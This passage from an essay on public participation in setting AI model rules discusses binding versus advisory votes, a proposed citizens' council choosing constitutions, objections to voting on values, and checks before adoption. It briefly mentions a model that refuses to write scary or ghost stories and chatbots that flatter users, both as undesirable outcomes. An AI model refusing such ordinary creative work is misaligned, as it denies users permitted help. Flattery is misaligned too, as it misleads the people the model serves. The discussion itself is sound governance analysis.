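An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company allows on its platforms, makes binding decisions about individual posts (level 4), but its broader policy opinions are only advisory (level 1). The board has real power over those posts, but it is not democratic in the sense of representing the public, because Meta did not design it to do that.

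Advisory votes let a developer correct mistakes, but they also let it adopt only the results it already wanted, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. A binding vote removes that doubt but forces the developer to implement the mistakes too. If the 2023 result had been binding, Anthropic would have had to release a model that refused to write scary stories and described itself as constantly learning.

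Ovadya and colleagues accept this risk, so they also assess the quality of the process. Participants should be representative and well informed, and have time to deliberate. The process should withstand manipulation and produce a result specific enough to carry out. The company also needs a legal or technical way to bind itself. The 2023 exercise falls short on deliberation in particular, because participants voted on one another's statements but never discussed them.

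Level 2 seems the best fit for methods as unproven as these. The developer keeps a veto but has to state the grounds for it in advance. OpenAI could have announced before its exercise that it would reject any change that made individual political targeting easier. It would then have rejected the proposal under a published rule, and participants would have known the limits before they spent time on the question. A developer can also make a vote binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a certain test.

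The case for giving up power is stronger for some decisions than others. Ovadya and colleagues look for effects on third parties, people who can't reasonably opt out, and consequences large enough to justify a vote. How a chatbot handles political disputes meets the first two conditions, because elections affect people who never use it. The length of its answers meets neither, because it affects only the user, who can ask for a shorter one.

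### A citizens' council

Developers might also adopt rules chosen by the public because a large customer insists on it. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 Americans, drawn by lot to be representative, who would choose three constitutions for AI models. Federal agencies would then buy only models that follow one of the three.

Members would serve for two years after three months of training. The candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform, but it would not choose between the constitutions. A developer could refuse all three if it gave up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so and thinks many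 private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

Because the council would select finished documents, its members would approve the exact text that developers use, which participants in the two earlier exercises never did. But this would give power to whoever writes the documents. AI companies already have constitutions to submit, while a citizens' group would need 100,000 signatures before the council looked at its proposal. Experts from government and industry would also compile the training materials, so companies would help brief the people choosing between their texts.

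The counting rule would strongly affect which groups get a constitution they want. If each of the 100 members could vote for three constitutions and the three with the most votes won, a united group of 51 could choose all three. A proportional rule could guarantee one to any united group of 34. But developers would then pick from the three, and if they all picked the same one because it was closest to their existing rules, the other groups' choices would have no effect on any model.

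The proposal is a sketch that nobody has tried. It would bind the government but give developers only a financial reason to comply. Its success also depends on whether a model trained on a constitution follows it, which the government body would have to measure.

### Objections to voting on values

Majorities can believe false things and vote for rules that treat a minority badly. One reply is that a vote can be worthwhile even if the voters are wrong about morality. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into a machine. A fair process would give nobody an arbitrary advantage, and people might accept its result even if they had voted against it.

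This argument is persuasive when several answers are reasonable, as with A and B, but it doesn't help someone whom the winning rule harms. The usual safeguard is to exclude basic rights and questions of fact from the vote, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a basic right. The objection also applies to a developer's staff, who can be just as wrong as the public and are fewer and less varied. It is therefore a better argument for limiting what a vote can decide than for leaving everything to the company.

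A second complaint is that preferences are not values. People may enjoy a flattering answer without thinking chatbots should flatter, and a ranking records only the enjoyment. Ovadya and colleagues similarly distinguish what people choose in the moment from what they would choose on reflection. They treat a large gap between the two as a reason to use a democratic process, provided it gives people time to think.

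Asking about principles instead of responses doesn't remove the difficulty. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study could approve principles without knowing what they would lead to in practice, so the researchers suggest showing people examples of model behaviour next time. An organiser could ask about erotica once as OpenAI did, and again with the trade-off included, such as whether to allow it if the age check lets one in eight minors through. If the answers differ sharply, the second set is the better guide to a rule, because the first shows what people like to read.

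The third objection is that a company can hold a consultation, adopt the suggestions it likes and then present its own decisions as the will of the public. Ovadya and colleagues reply that a scale with definite levels lets outsiders check such claims, and that people have often used the gap between democratic promises and practice to demand more democracy. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or run such processes, so they have an interest in seeing more of them, but the levels are clear enough for a sceptic to apply.

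A harder test is whether a vote has made a company do something it did not already want to do. OpenAI published its data and explained which requests it had rejected, which counts in its favour. But the change it adopted on political content clarified its existing view. On that evidence, the exercise improved the Spec's wording, but calling the Spec democratically chosen because of it would be misleading. Huang and colleagues raise a related worry about their own work, that votes on model behaviour could distract from decisions the public has no say in, such as how AI companies are governed.

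### Checks before adoption

An organiser can catch many of these faults before a developer adopts the result.

The organiser can recount the same votes under other rules to see which clauses depend on the formula. Among the 100 voters, a recount would show that A, B and C can each win. Suppose one statement has 95% support in the first group and 77% in the second, and another has 84% in both. Under the bridging score used in 2023, the first statement gets 0.73 and passes the cut-off, and the second gets 0.71 and fails. If the organiser instead ranks statements by support in the least supportive group, the second statement ranks higher. Clauses that pass under every reasonable rule can go into the text, and the organiser can put the others to another vote. Anyone can try this on the public constitution, since its voting data are public.

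**Testing on new voters.** OpenAI's automated method kept changes that fitted the rankings it had already collected, so some of them may reflect quirks of those 1,000 people. The cheapest remedy is to set aside a fifth of the participants, draft the changes without their rankings, and check whether the changes fit those rankings as well as they fit the rest. A fresh sample is better because it also shows whether the first group was unusual. With 400 new people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is enough to confirm a clear majority but not one of 51 to 49.

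**Participants can confirm the text.** OpenAI says that to find out whether its proposals are right, it would need to go back to people and ask about the change and its effects on the model. The organiser could show each person the original statement, the final clause and two or three answers it would produce, and ask whether the clause still means what they voted for. Participants might have rejected "least scary" at this point if one of the examples had been a refusal to write a ghost story. To check whether people are reading carefully, the organiser can mix in a few clauses whose meaning staff have deliberately changed. If participants approve those just as readily, their approval of the rest means little. The organiser should later tell anyone who saw an altered clause which one it was.

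Developers should test whether the trained model follows the public's rules. Comparing models that differ only in their constitution, as Huang and colleagues did, is the right design. Several training runs per constitution would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The test questions should also match the clauses, since general tests of mathematics or helpfulness can't show whether a model treats people with disabilities better. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. Its newer models complied more than its older ones, though part of the apparent gain came from judging older models by newer rules.

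If B had won among the 100 voters, the developer could give the model 200 political disputes that it had not seen in training and count how often it set out both sides without taking a position. Some of the disputes should be about well-established facts, because a model that learns B too broadly may treat even the moon landings as an open question. The voters could then compare its answers with the old model's, without knowing which was which. The developer should also decide beforehand what to do if the model fails. It can train the model again or send the clause back to the voters. If staff rewrite the clause themselves, the new version will not have the voters' approval.
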